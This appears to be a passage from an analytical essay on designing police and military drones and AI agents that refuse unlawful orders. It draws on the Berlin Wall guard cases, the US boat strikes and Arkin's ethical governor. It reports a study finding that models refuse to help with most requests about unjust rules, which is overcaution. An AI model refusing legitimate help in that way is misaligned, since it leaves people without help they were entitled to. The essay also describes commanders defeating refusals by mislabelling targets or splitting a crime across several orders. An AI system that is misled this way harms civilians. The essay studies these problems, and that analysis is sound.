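A learned judgement is closest to the doctrine's own language. Canada's code defines a manifestly unlawful order as one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". A developer could train a model on thousands of orders that people have labelled as shocking or acceptable, or could simply ask a language model how an ordinary person would react. Some evidence that this could work comes from a study, described in Lawfare, that compared how language models and people judge negligence. Like human jurors, the models cared more about whether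 a precaution was common than about its cost and effectiveness, which is the reverse of what most legal scholars recommend. In other comparisons the models' judgements differed from people's, sometimes depending on which model the researchers used. This evidence is only suggestive, because judging negligence is very different from judging an order to commit a massacre.

A model that resembles ordinary people will also have their blind spots, such as the one Haim Levy admitted to after Kafr Qasim. If it is trained on the opinions of a society that has grown used to shooting protesters, it may treat the commander's order as normal. It may also learn patterns that nobody intended. The workshop considered a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime and therefore refuses a man's request that it would grant to a woman. In a police force, such a model's refusal could depend on whether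 the commander on duty was a man or a woman.

A learned judgement is the hardest for commanders to predict, because they have no text to read and the next software update may change which orders the machine refuses. But it may react to the blockade of water, or to a new kind of cruelty, even if nobody described it in advance. Where the fleet has a human operator, it makes sense to let only the list stop the machine, and to use the legal test and the learned judgement to alert the operator to possible crimes outside the list. Those crimes will still happen if the operator is willing to allow them.

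### What armies tell their soldiers

Armies have had rules for decades on which orders human soldiers must refuse, and the wording varies widely. Grimal and Pollard compared the rules of nine states and sorted them into narrow, treaty-based and wide groups. Six of the nine are enough to show the range.

| Group | State | Orders a soldier should not or need not obey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | United States | Unlawful orders, including any order to commit a crime |
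| Narrow | United Kingdom | Unlawful commands |
| Treaty-based | France | Orders contrary to the customs of war, the law of armed conflict or ratified treaties |
| Treaty-based | Canada | Orders that would shock the conscience of every right-thinking person |
| Wide | Germany | Orders that violate human dignity, are of no use for service, or that the soldier cannot reasonably be expected to carry out |
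| Wide | Democratic Republic of the Congo | Orders that manifestly infringe human rights, public freedoms or morality |

Read literally, the American and British wording covers more orders than the manifest test does, because many unlawful orders are not obviously unlawful. Only the presumption that orders are lawful keeps the rule narrow in practice. A programmer who copied the manual's sentence without the presumption would build a machine that refuses far more orders than the army intends. Canada is hard to classify, and Grimal and Pollard count it as wide in their discussion but as treaty-based in their summary chart.

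German law requires a soldier to refuse an order that would be a crime or would violate someone else's dignity. It allows him to refuse, but doesn't require it, when an order degrades him personally or has no proper purpose, such as an order to clean a superior's boots. This permission exists for the soldier's sake. A drone has no dignity to protect, so a designer who borrows from German law needs to include only the orders that a soldier must refuse.

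To show how much narrow and wide rules can differ, Grimal and Pollard compare two officers who objected to the same war. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to go to Iraq with his brigade in June 2006 because he believed the war was illegal. The army charged him with missing his unit's movement, contempt toward officials and conduct unbecoming an officer. The court-martial did not let him argue that the war was illegal, because American military courts treat the legality of a deployment order as a political question that judges cannot decide.

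In February 2007 the military judge declared a mistrial after throwing out an agreement in which Watada had admitted that he did not deploy (JURIST, *Mistrial declared in court-martial of US Army officer opposing Iraq war*, 2007). A federal judge then barred a second court-martial on three of the five charges because it would have tried him twice for the same offence (JURIST, *Federal judge rules Iraq war objector cannot face second court-martial*, 2008). The army eventually let him resign with a discharge classed as "other than honorable" (Los Angeles Times, *Army to discharge officer who refused to go to Iraq*).

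The German officer, a 48-year-old major, stopped work in April 2003 on software for a military weapons system because he thought it could also support operations in Iraq. A military court demoted him to captain. The Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in June 2005, writing in its summary of the ruling that freedom of conscience "cannot be superseded by an order" (quoted in DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance*, 2005). Schultz explains in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that the judges asked whether the major's decision was serious, deep and binding on him, and deliberately did not ask whether it was right. They expressed "grave concerns" about the legality of the war, but the acquittal did not depend on the war being illegal.

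The two cases illustrate narrow and wide triggers less well than they seem to. Grimal and Pollard concede that both are about whether a war was lawful, whereas their subject is how soldiers fight one. The major also won because the German constitution protects a person's conscience even when it is mistaken, and a drone has no conscience. Grimal and Pollard come close to this point when they discuss three reasons a soldier may have for disobeying (preventing a wrong, following his conscience and avoiding harm to himself). They think that arguably only the first applies to a machine.

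Watada's case is more useful to a designer because it shows that the refusal trigger should not depend on whether a war is legal. To assess the war's legality, the German court had to interpret twelve years of Security Council resolutions and take a position on preventive self-defence. Whether or not its conclusion was right, illegality that takes so much work to find is not manifest. If a fleet had stayed on the ground because of how its software interpreted those resolutions, a software team would have taken a decision about war away from elected politicians.

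From the national rules, Grimal and Pollard derive three "tracks" that a machine could follow, each of which pairs a standard of care in attack with a standard for refusal:

- On Track 1, it takes reasonable precautions, with an eye to the wider mission, and refuses only what it knows or should know to be manifestly unlawful.
- On Track 2, it takes every practicable precaution and refuses any order that would breach the customs of war or an applicable treaty.
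- On Track 3, it takes all necessary precautions, and may also refuse because an order offends human dignity or personal morality, has no reasonable chance of success, or does not fit national policy.

They draw on all three but adopt none whole. Track 1, in their view, gives the mission too much weight against the lives of civilians. Under Track 3, a soldier with one ordinary grenade and one that can check for civilians would have to use the better one at once, though he might need it more in the crowded town ahead. Human dignity is also undefined, and they doubt that anyone could apply it to war, which sacrifices lives on purpose. Their own proposal puts each order through a four-stage procedure. The machine would check orders against the law and the rules of engagement "as though it was a military lawyer", and would also look for bad motives such as revenge or fear.

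Checking orders against the rules of engagement is less radical than it sounds. A drone that refuses a captain's order because it breaks the general's rules is obeying the general, who can change those rules. Checking motives is more radical. Grimal and Pollard want the machine to reject even a lawful order if it shows signs of this kind of human error, so a strike on a lawful target might go ahead when a calm officer orders it and stop when an angry one does. Commanders could not plan around that inconsistency. Checking motives also would not protect the people on the square if their commander is calm.

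### How sure the machine must be

A court can call an order manifestly unlawful without saying how likely it was to be unlawful, but software that has to act on uncertain evidence needs a threshold of probability above which it refuses. One way to set that threshold is to compare the harm of obeying an unlawful order with the harm of refusing a lawful one.

Let p be the probability that an order is unlawful, given everything the machine knows. Let c_r be the cost of a wrongful refusal and c_o the cost of wrongful obedience, and suppose that correct responses cost nothing. If the machine refuses, it makes a mistake whenever the order was lawful, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_r. If it obeys, the expected cost is p × c_o. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

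p × c_o > (1 − p) × c_r

Adding p × c_r to both sides and dividing by c_r + c_o gives the rule:

refuse when p > c_r / (c_r + c_o)

If wrongful obedience is nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, the machine should refuse any order whose probability of being unlawful exceeds a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. It should therefore refuse an order that has a 15 per cent chance of being unlawful, even though that order is probably lawful. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.95, roughly what "manifest" suggests in everyday speech, is right only if wrongful refusal is nineteen times as bad as wrongful obedience.

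Hardly anyone believes that about shooting prisoners. The doctrine's high bar rests largely on fairness to the soldier instead, and it concerns how obvious an order's illegality is, not how probable. Shadmi's change of the curfew, for example, was almost certainly illegal but not manifestly so.

The harm from a wrong decision also varies from one order to the next. At the sit-in, a wrongful refusal means that people stay on the square until officers arrive to carry them off, while wrongful obedience may kill hundreds. If wrongful obedience is 999 times as bad as wrongful refusal, the threshold for refusal is 0.001. In a hostage rescue, a wrongful refusal may kill as many people as wrongful obedience would, which puts the threshold near 0.5.

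A machine that weighed these harms afresh each time would be very hard to predict. It is better for the authorities to set thresholds in advance for a few classes of order, such as firing on a crowd, firing on an identified attacker, and making an arrest, so that a commander can look them up. Somebody must then state publicly how many failed operations are acceptable to prevent one killing. Officials will dislike doing this, but any threshold already implies such a number.

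The formula allows a machine only to obey or refuse, but often it could also ask for clarification. Under Australian doctrine, a soldier who receives an ambiguous order should ask for clarification and, if none is available, stay within the law of armed conflict. A drone can ask too, and this makes sense when the delay would do less harm than the mistake it may prevent. Asking the commander helps when an order is careless, but a commander who gave a criminal order will simply confirm it, so someone else has to answer.

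### A machine that knows more law than a soldier

Part of the case for the doctrine's high bar is that soldiers are not lawyers. That reason would not apply to a machine that is better at law than most lawyers. Grimal and Pollard expect machines to carry complete databases of international humanitarian law. According to Lawfare, AI's legal skill has also improved quickly, from GPT-3.5 earning no better than a B on law school exams in 2022 to OpenAI's o3 earning several A+ grades by the spring of 2025. Workshop participants discussed a suggestion that algorithms might be held to a higher standard of care than people, as professionals are compared with laypeople. Under that standard, a machine would have to refuse an unlawful order it could recognise, even if a soldier could not.

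But requiring that the crime be obvious also helps the commander. As a person of ordinary understanding himself, he can usually tell in advance which orders his subordinates will find obviously criminal. He cannot foresee a refusal based on a treaty provision he has never heard of, and he has no quick way to judge whether the machine has read it correctly. An A+ in a law exam also doesn't show that the machine can establish the facts, because the examiner supplies them. Over the square, the facts may be hard to establish even though the law is easy.

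The word "manifest" covers two kinds of doubt that a designer can separate: doubt about the law, such as whether police may shoot peaceful protesters for refusing to move, and doubt about the facts, such as whether these protesters are peaceful. When the law is in doubt, it seems wise for the machine still to refuse only acts that nearly everyone knows to be criminal, even if it knows much more law than most people. It can use its extra knowledge to give warnings. When the facts are in doubt, the cost formula is the better guide, and it will often require the machine to refuse even when it is well short of certain that the facts make the order unlawful. The commander then knows which kinds of act the fleet will refuse and is unsure only about how it will judge the facts.

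### When unlawful orders are rare

Even a very accurate machine may be wrong in most of its refusals, because nearly all the orders it receives are lawful.

Suppose a fleet receives 100,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, and refuses 95 per cent of the unlawful ones, or 9.5 on average. If it also wrongly refuses 0.1 per cent of the 99,990 lawful orders, it makes about 100 wrongful refusals, and only about 9 per cent of its refusals are correct. If the rate of wrongful refusal is 0.001 per cent, it makes about one wrongful refusal, and about 90 per cent of its refusals are correct. Reducing an already low rate a hundredfold therefore turns a machine that people will learn to ignore into one they can trust. Whether any system achieves such rates has to be tested.

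A machine can be worth having even if only nine per cent of its refusals are correct, depending on how much worse wrongful obedience is than wrongful refusal. If wrongful obedience is nine times as bad, preventing 9.5 crimes is worth 85.5 wrongful refusals. The machine makes 100, so the city would do slightly better without it. If wrongful obedience is 99 times as bad, the machine is well worth having. But officers who have seen ten false alarms for every real one will treat the next refusal as another software fault and press for an easy way to bypass it.

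The share of refusals that are correct also depends on who is in charge. If 1,000 of the 100,000 orders were unlawful instead of 10, as they might be under a government that has turned on its citizens, the same machine, with the same 0.1 per cent rate of wrongful refusal, would make about 950 correct refusals and 99 wrongful ones, so about 91 per cent would be correct. In a decent police force, where few orders are unlawful, the requirement therefore tends to look like a nuisance. An honest police chief might have the refusals removed for that reason, and a dishonest successor could then use the machine to carry out unlawful orders.

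### What the wording of an order hides

In the cases so far, the machine had accurate information about what it was being ordered to do. But a commander can avoid a refusal by lying about the target. If he labels a minibus full of families "hostile vehicle" and orders the drones to destroy it, nothing in the text of the order is unlawful. A soldier who believed the label would usually be innocent. The ICRC, the Red Cross committee whose study contains Rule 154, teaches soldiers that obeying an illegal order makes them guilty of a war crime only if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it illegal.

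That rule settles who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the families in the minibus. A trigger that accepts the commander's description of the target doesn't protect them either, whether it is a list, a legal test or a learned judgement. The machine has to check the description against its own camera footage and any other records it can access. It also has to consider what people tell it, because in the hostage rescue the officers inside the building see a gunman whom the drone can't. How far to believe an unconfirmed report is a question about p, and it is reasonable to demand more confirmation where acting on a false report would kill more people.

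A crime is harder to detect when it is divided among several orders. Suppose the commander never orders anyone to shoot protesters. He has patrol robots close the side streets, which police do at most large gatherings. He tells the camera drones to stop recording to save their batteries. He has an AI agent publish a notice that the square will be a restricted area from five o'clock. The armed drones already have a standing instruction, written for an army depot, to fire on intruders in restricted areas. Each order has an innocent explanation, but together they lead the drones to massacre the protesters. Kafr Qasim was partly like this, since the new curfew and the order to shoot came from different officers.

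Another invented calculation shows why a machine that sees only part of a criminal plan may not recognise the crime. Suppose one police operation in 10,000 is criminal, and each of four steps is ten times as common in criminal operations as in lawful ones, independently of the others. A machine that sees one step should put the probability of a crime at about 0.1 per cent. The probability rises to about 1 per cent with two steps, 9 per cent with three and 50 per cent with all four. If the threshold for refusal is 10 per cent, a machine that sees the whole plan refuses, while four machines that see one step each all obey.

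The obvious remedy is to let the machines remember earlier orders and share them, but the controller must then deal with a fleet that infers his intentions from everything he has done that week. Lawful operations also share steps with unlawful ones. A flood evacuation, for example, closes streets and restricts areas, and a machine that multiplies the odds as if each step were independent evidence will wrongly infer an unlawful plan.

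Lethal force allows a simpler defence. However a commander divides the plan, some machine must eventually fire at someone, and it can be built to check the person it is aiming at rather than rely on how the order describes them. Coercion through paperwork may have no such final act. An AI agent that selects people for arrest might receive one request for everyone with unpaid fines, another for everyone who attended a rally, and a third to issue warrants for the names on both lists. Each warrant would be valid on its face, but together they would result in the arrest of the opposition. No short list of forbidden acts would cover this. The agent would need a rule about purpose, or a person who reviews the pattern of arrests, and controllers will find either harder to predict than a ban on shooting.

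### A trigger for the square

For the armed drones, the city could define which orders to refuse with one rule: a drone does not fire at a person unless there is evidence, apart from the order itself, that this person is about to kill or seriously injure someone. This rule would be the only entry on a closed list. Its content comes from the police standard for lethal force, and the drone has to judge only the facts.

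The drones must refuse an order to clear the square with live fire, because people who refuse to leave aren't threatening anyone's life. If the commander adds that there are gunmen in the crowd, the drones still refuse to fire on the crowd, but they will fire at a man whom their cameras show aiming a rifle at someone. The same rules apply in the restricted area, because entering it doesn't make anyone dangerous.

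The trigger will sometimes be wrong. If a police marksman sees a gunman whom the drones cannot see, and no second source confirms his report, the drones will hold fire and somebody may die. Because the commander knows this beforehand, he can keep armed officers near places the cameras do not cover. The sentence also leaves out the blockade of water and the arrests, which need their own entries or reviewers. It assumes, too, that the police standard for lethal force stays in place when a government decrees that shooting protesters is legal.

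## Deciding whose law the machine applies

The rule for the armed drones comes from the police standard for lethal force, and governments can change that standard. Suppose that at noon on the third day of the sit-in, the president signs a decree declaring that anyone who stays on the square after a police warning is an insurgent, and that police may shoot insurgents. At five the commander repeats his order. If the drones check orders against the law in force, the order they had to refuse that morning is now lawful, and they open fire. Whoever specifies the fleet must therefore choose which law it applies, and that choice determines who can make the drones stop refusing.

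### Four sources of law

The simplest choice is to apply the statutes and decrees in force. Commanders can look them up, and the machine does not have to assess whether they are just. This gives power over the machines to whoever can change the law fastest, which in an emergency is usually a president or a cabinet. It also gives some power to the contractor who loads new laws into the fleet's database, because a forged decree would have the same effect as a real one.

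If the machine applies the constitution as courts read it, judges gain power. In most democracies a court would probably strike down the noon decree, but not by five o'clock. Until the court rules, the machine can presume that the decree is valid, which lets the president enforce it that afternoon, or it can act on a prediction of the ruling, which gives the software the authority of a court. Neither option would restrain a president who has packed the court. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that one district judge could redirect every law-following agent in the country, so they suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country might hear such disputes first. A ruler would find the panel harder to capture, but it would probably be no faster.

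No single ruler can repeal the international law against crimes such as genocide and war crimes. But relying on it gives the power to decide what the machine must refuse to the states that negotiate treaties and to international judges, whom the city's voters did not elect. A government that has stayed out of the International Criminal Court is unlikely to accept police drones that follow the court's rulings. International criminal law is also too narrow for the example of the square, since a single shooting of protesters may not be a crime under the Rome Statute.

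The remaining choice is a fixed core, a short list of acts that no later decree can make permissible. The city's one-sentence trigger could be the only entry on the list, and the noon decree would then change nothing. This gives power to the people who draft the list and those who control the software that enforces it. They may make mistakes that an elected government would be unable to correct, so a slow amendment procedure would help. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution only by voting for the change twice, with an election in between. A similar procedure for the drones would let voters correct a bad rule but would keep a president from removing a good one between noon and five.

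A city can combine these sources by fixing a core of refusals and applying ordinary law to everything else. Decrees that add refusals also need a check, even if no decree can remove the core, because a ruler who can't make the drones shoot could still order them to refuse to defend parliament while his supporters storm it.

### The Berlin Wall guards

After 1990, German courts had to decide what a subordinate should have done when his own state's law appeared to permit a killing. About two and a half million people had fled East Germany by 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall and fortified the border with mines and automatic-fire devices. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) gives an official toll of 264 deaths at the border and mentions another count of 938. Nobody knows the true number, because East Germany kept the incidents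 secret.

Section 27 of East Germany's State Borders Act of 1982 made firearms a last resort for border guards. Its second paragraph allowed them to shoot to prevent what appeared to be a serious crime. The section also required them to spare life where possible and give first aid to the wounded. Illegal border crossing counted as a serious crime only in aggravated cases, but the authorities interpreted "aggravated" broadly.

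The orders were much harsher than the statute. In 1962 the National Defence Council, which set border policy, decided that guards should arrest "border violators" or, if necessary, "annihilate" them. The Berlin Regional Court later found that official practice had deliberately gone beyond the wording of the statute. Guards followed their training and political instruction. If someone got across, those on duty could expect the military prosecutor to investigate.

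On 1 December 1984 two guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, in the back as he climbed the Berlin Wall with a ladder. Nobody gave him first aid, and by the time he reached a hospital two hours later he had bled to death. The guards' superiors congratulated them and regretted only how much ammunition they had used.

According to Moens's *The German Border Guard Cases*, most of the guards tried after reunification relied on East German law, particularly on superior orders. On 3 November 1992, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, ruled on Schmidt's death. It accepted that section 27, as East Germany had applied it, covered the shooting, but refused to recognise that justification, drawing on an idea of the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch.

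Radbruch had been a justice minister in the Weimar Republic, and the Nazis dismissed him from his professorship in 1933. In a 1946 essay he argued that judges should normally apply even an unjust statute, because people need the law to be predictable. But if the statute's conflict with justice becomes intolerable, it must give way. He added that when lawmakers deliberately betray equality, the core of justice, in making a rule, that rule is not law at all. Lawyers usually shorten Radbruch's formula to "extreme injustice is not law".

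The Federal Court also argued that judges could not have used section 27 to excuse killing an unarmed fugitive if they had read it in the light of East Germany's own constitution and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. East Germany had in 1974 ratified the covenant, a UN treaty that protects the right to life and the freedom to leave one's country.

The European Court of Human Rights considered an earlier shooting in *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001). In February 1972 a conscript-age guard, identified in the judgment as K.-H. W., and a colleague saw Manfred Weylandt, aged 29, swimming away from East Berlin. They shouted, fired warning shots, and fired five bursts of two shots each. One shot hit Weylandt in the head and he drowned. Each guard received a decoration and 150 marks, and officials told Weylandt's widow that he had killed himself.

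The Regional Court gave K.-H. W. a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. It acknowledged that he had been intensely indoctrinated in an army that demanded absolute obedience, but held that even a private should have seen that shooting an unarmed man was inhumane. It added that he could have fired into the water without fear of punishment, because nobody could have traced the bullets. In 1994 the Federal Court upheld the conviction, finding the act so dreadful that its illegality must have been obvious "even to an indoctrinated person".

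The courts also convicted East Germany's leaders. Heinz Kessler, a former defence minister, received seven and a half years and his deputy Fritz Streletz five and a half. Egon Krenz, the last Communist Party leader, was convicted later. All of them argued that Germany was punishing them for acts that were legal at the time, and Krenz called it "winner's justice", RFE/RL reported. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this argument from Kessler and Streletz in 1996. It held that the absolute ban on retroactive punishment applies only where laws are made under democracy, the separation of powers and respect for fundamental rights, and so did not cover East Germany's border regime.

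In March 2001 the European Court of Human Rights reached the same result, but relied mainly on East Germany's own texts. The constitution and the Borders Act required respect for life and proportionate force. The court held that a practice that deprived those texts of their substance could not count as law, and that leaders who had created the appearance of legality could not then use it as a defence. In *Concurring Opinion of Judge Levits* (2001), Levits separately discussed how the interpretation of law differs between democratic and socialist regimes. The court also upheld the guard's conviction, although three judges dissented.

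To apply Radbruch's formula, a machine would have to judge how unjust a statute is and at what point injustice becomes intolerable. If it followed the European Court's reasoning instead, it would have to apply the statute's written protections even when the officials giving it orders disregard them. The second requirement is easier to specify, but it works only if the regime has left such protections in its laws.

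### A machine at the Wall

East Germany used machines to kill at the border. Kessler's conviction covered seven deaths, five of them from mines. With mines, a guard who did not want to kill could not avoid it by aiming badly.

Suppose the guards at the Wall had been armed drones that checked orders against the statutes in force. Such a drone might well have spared Weylandt, because the Regional Court found that his attempt to swim across was not a serious crime under East Germany's own code. It would probably have shot Schmidt if it used the authorities' definition of a serious crossing. A drone that applied the constitution would have needed a court able to overrule the party, and East Germany had none. The UN treaty came too late for Weylandt. It also allows states some restrictions on leaving, so a drone applying it would have had to assess whether the restriction and the force used to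 impose it were proportionate.

Radbruch's formula would have been the hardest to build in. A designer could train a model on examples of intolerable injustice, but in East Germany the party would have chosen the examples. If the training data had included the border guards' record, with the medals and bonuses they received, the model would have learned to shoot people swimming to the West.

A fixed core containing the city's rule would have stopped both shootings, since neither a man swimming away nor a man on a ladder is about to kill or seriously injure anyone. A very short specification would therefore have been enough to make a machine refuse to shoot at the Wall. But the government buying the drones wanted the fugitives dead, so the rule would have had to be in place before that government took power, or a foreign supplier would have had to build it in and keep the buyer from removing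 it.

Drones would also have taken away the kind of disobedience that the Regional Court thought was open to K.-H. W. A guard could miss on purpose and claim bad light, but a drone's refusal leaves a record, so a regime would know about it at once and could start looking for a way to prevent further refusals.

### When government lawyers approve the order

In a state with working courts and elections, the dispute is usually between the government's own lawyers, who say that an order is lawful, and other competent lawyers, who say that it is not, as with the recent American strikes on suspected drug boats. The law in such a state is seldom as discredited as East Germany's border regime.

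On 2 September 2025 US forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean, killing eleven people. President Trump said they were Venezuelan gang members carrying drugs. Further strikes followed there and in the eastern Pacific, and by the end of the year they had killed more than a hundred people. The administration told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels and called the people it targeted "unlawful combatants". The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch, approved the campaign in a classified opinion. The Washington Post reported in November that the opinion also concluded that personnel who took part would not be open to prosecution.

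Many specialists in the law of war rejected the premise. They argued that smuggling drugs is a crime but not an armed attack, and that without an armed conflict the people on the boats were suspects. The authorities may arrest suspects but may not kill them unless they threaten someone's life. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the strikes violated international human rights law.

On 28 November the Washington Post reported that two men had survived the first missile on 2 September and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. It also reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody, which he denied. The White House confirmed the second strike and said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it lawfully.

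The Defense Department's law of war manual illustrates the duty to disobey with almost exactly this case: "orders to fire upon the shipwrecked would be clearly illegal". The example goes back to the firing on the *Llandovery Castle*'s lifeboats. But members of Congress who watched the video in December disagreed about what it showed. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw men trying to right their boat and stay in the fight, while Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw two men in distress on a wreck that could not move.

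Ten days before the report about the survivors, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies published a video reminding people still serving that they could, and must, refuse illegal orders. The video did not name a specific order. Trump called it seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH", and the Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to reduce Kelly's retirement rank.

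The video's statement of the law was ordinary, since military manuals contain the same duty. The reaction shows how partisan the duty can become once people suspect it applies to orders now being given. A legislature that wants a fixed core for its machines would do well to agree on it before anyone knows whose orders it will stop. The core also has to name particular acts, because a general instruction to refuse illegal orders would leave open the question that divided the government's lawyers from their critics, as do contracts that permit a military to put an AI system to "any lawful use".

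The boat strikes also show that a machine may refuse different orders depending on whether it applies the rules of war or those of policing. A drone that followed the city's police rule would have refused both strikes on 2 September. A drone that followed the rules of war, and accepted the government's claim to be at war, would have carried out the first strike and refused the second only if it classified the survivors as shipwrecked. The decree about insurgents on the square is likewise an attempt to replace police rules with the rules of war. Neither the commander nor the government's lawyers should be able to move a police fleet to wartime rules on their own authority.

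The machine could treat an official legal opinion as evidence, giving very little weight to approval from lawyers who approve nearly every order. Suppose the machine assigns a 50 per cent probability that an order is unlawful, and government lawyers approve 99 per cent of the lawful orders they review. Their approval should lower that probability to about 9 per cent if they approve 10 per cent of unlawful orders, but only to about 48 per cent if they approve 90 per cent of them.

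These numbers are invented, and no government would accept a drone that rates its lawyers. Fixed rules are better. An act in the core stays forbidden even if a legal opinion permits it. Outside the core, the machine should not stop an order over a contested legal question anyway, so it can follow the opinion, record that it did so and alert the human operator. It should trust the opinion's factual claims, such as that everyone on a boat is a combatant, no more than it trusts a commander's label on a minibus. If the critics are right, these rules would have let some unlawful boat strikes through, and courts, Congress and human officers would still have had to deal with them.

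### Reading the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would have AI agents follow a much broader body of law than a fixed core, though not every law. They give the most weight to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and they care far more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. They would also let an agent take some legal risks, since people do so every day and the law sometimes develops because somebody tested it.

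Many crimes require a state of mind, such as intent, which an AI agent may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the legal test could instead be what harm a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected. Under this test, nobody would have to argue about whether a drone that fired into a crowd meant to kill.

They leave open whether an agent should rely on its own reading of the law or predict what a court would decide. They find prediction appealing because it ties the agent to a human authority, but they think it needs limits. An agent must not count an act as legal because it expects to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. They compare this to US federal courts estimating how a state's highest court would rule, which obviously should not consider whether a judge would take bribes. Prediction also gives little guidance on rules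 that bind the executive but are unlikely to reach a court, which may include many rules on secret military operations.

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's own values partly because lawyers broadly agree on where to find it, and because courts can settle disputes about its meaning. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) raises two objections to this preference. One is that O'Keefe and colleagues never explain why it should be technically easier to make an AI system follow the law than any other set of values.

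The other objection concerns the letter and the spirit of the law. An agent that follows only the letter may defeat a rule's purpose by taking the nearest action the wording does not forbid. On the square, a drone forbidden to shoot might drive people into a river. An agent that follows the spirit must work out the rule's purpose, which takes moral and social judgement. Hernandez Delgado concludes that this brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. Participants in the 2025 workshop whose proceedings Lawfare published raised the same issue when they asked whether a law-following AI should be textualist, keeping to the words of the law, or purposivist, reading them in light of their aim.

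In the Berlin Wall cases, East German law as written was less harsh than the party's understanding of its purpose, which was to stop people leaving by any means. A purposivist drone that took its purposes from the party would have killed more people than a textualist one. The Federal Court also read the statute by its purpose, but took that purpose from human rights. Who defines the purpose therefore matters more than whether a machine interprets the law by purpose. For lethal force, a designer can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying the act and its one exception. For broader tasks, such as selecting people for arrest, Hernandez Delgado's objection seems right, and human reviewers will have to make those judgements.

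### Lawful orders that harm people

A machine that refuses every illegal order can still endanger the people it polices, because much oppression is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that an autocracy could use a law-following AI for repression, since the law might require it to block acts of resistance or report dissidents.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) provides some evidence about how current models treat unjust rules. The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests from imaginary users who wanted help getting around a rule. In most cases the rule had an obvious flaw: the authority behind it was illegitimate, its content was unjust, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One example was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. In the control cases the rule was just and properly applied. The rules came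 from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords.

The researchers put the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families. They used another model to classify each answer as usable help, an outright refusal or a deflection with sympathy or general information, without showing it which system had written the answer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these classifications and agreed with nearly all.

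The models declined to help in 75.4 per cent of the 19,430 responses about flawed rules, counting deflections as refusals. They helped in the other 24.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent of the control cases, so they distinguished weakly between good and bad rules. Some requests were for information that could be dangerous in itself, which might explain a refusal, but when Pattison and colleagues excluded those requests, the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the time.

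More than half of the responses that declined to help had discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience. Models could evidently recognise an unjust rule without acting on that recognition. Grok 4, the most helpful model, did not distinguish well between flawed rules and the control cases. It helped with 58 per cent of the requests about flawed rules, but also with a third of the control cases. No version of GPT-5.4 helped with more than about 11 per cent of the requests about flawed rules.

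The study tested chatbots asked to help citizens, so its results may not apply to an enforcer that takes orders from a state. A chatbot might also have good reason to be wary of a stranger's account of an unjust rule. The study included only cases of obvious injustice, so it doesn't show how models handle contested ones. Still, the findings give reason not to assume that a model that readily refuses to break rules will also protect people. The deference to rules that leads a model to refuse an illegal order could also lead it to enforce a cruel regulation.

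Reliable enforcement can itself do harm, as when an AI agent orders every arrest the law permits. The workshop proceedings in Lawfare note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and that automation could enforce rules more strictly than legislators ever expected.

A fixed core does not solve this problem. If the president drops the decree and instead orders the fleet to photograph every face on the square so that an agency can lawfully cancel those people's benefits, the drones will comply. To prevent that, the city would have to change the law or decide not to give the task to machines.

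## Building the capacity to refuse

Once a city has chosen a rule and its legal basis, engineers have to build the rule into the machine, somewhere between the commander's console and the gun. Published designs differ mainly in how much they leave to the machine's judgement. The simplest apply rules that people wrote and can read. At the other extreme, a language model tends to refuse unlawful orders because it was trained on examples, and nobody can identify the rule it follows.

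### A check before the shot

Between about 2007 and 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a control system for armed robots, partly with US Army money. Its best-known component is the ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines at a safe speed. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes it as a way to keep lethal action within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Any command to fire from the robot's other software must pass through the governor to reach the weapon, and the governor can replace it with a nonlethal command.

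The governor's constraints are either prohibitions, which describe when the robot must not fire, or obligations, which describe when its mission requires it to fire. Each constraint has a plain-language text for the operator and a logical formula for the machine. For example, the formula that protects cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

Before each shot, the governor checks whether the robot's certainty about its target meets a threshold that someone set before the mission. It then checks the prohibitions and stops the shot if any applies. If none applies, it checks for an obligation to fire, because the robot may not fire merely because nothing forbids it. Finally, it searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least harm to bystanders, and stops the shot if even that harm is too great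 for the importance of the target. Whenever it stops a shot, it reports the constraint responsible to the operator.

Arkin's group built a prototype of the governor but demonstrated it only in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters attending a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers had set the drone's other software to attack every enemy it identified, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected every bombing position that would have damaged either building and chose one that might still kill the people in the taxi.

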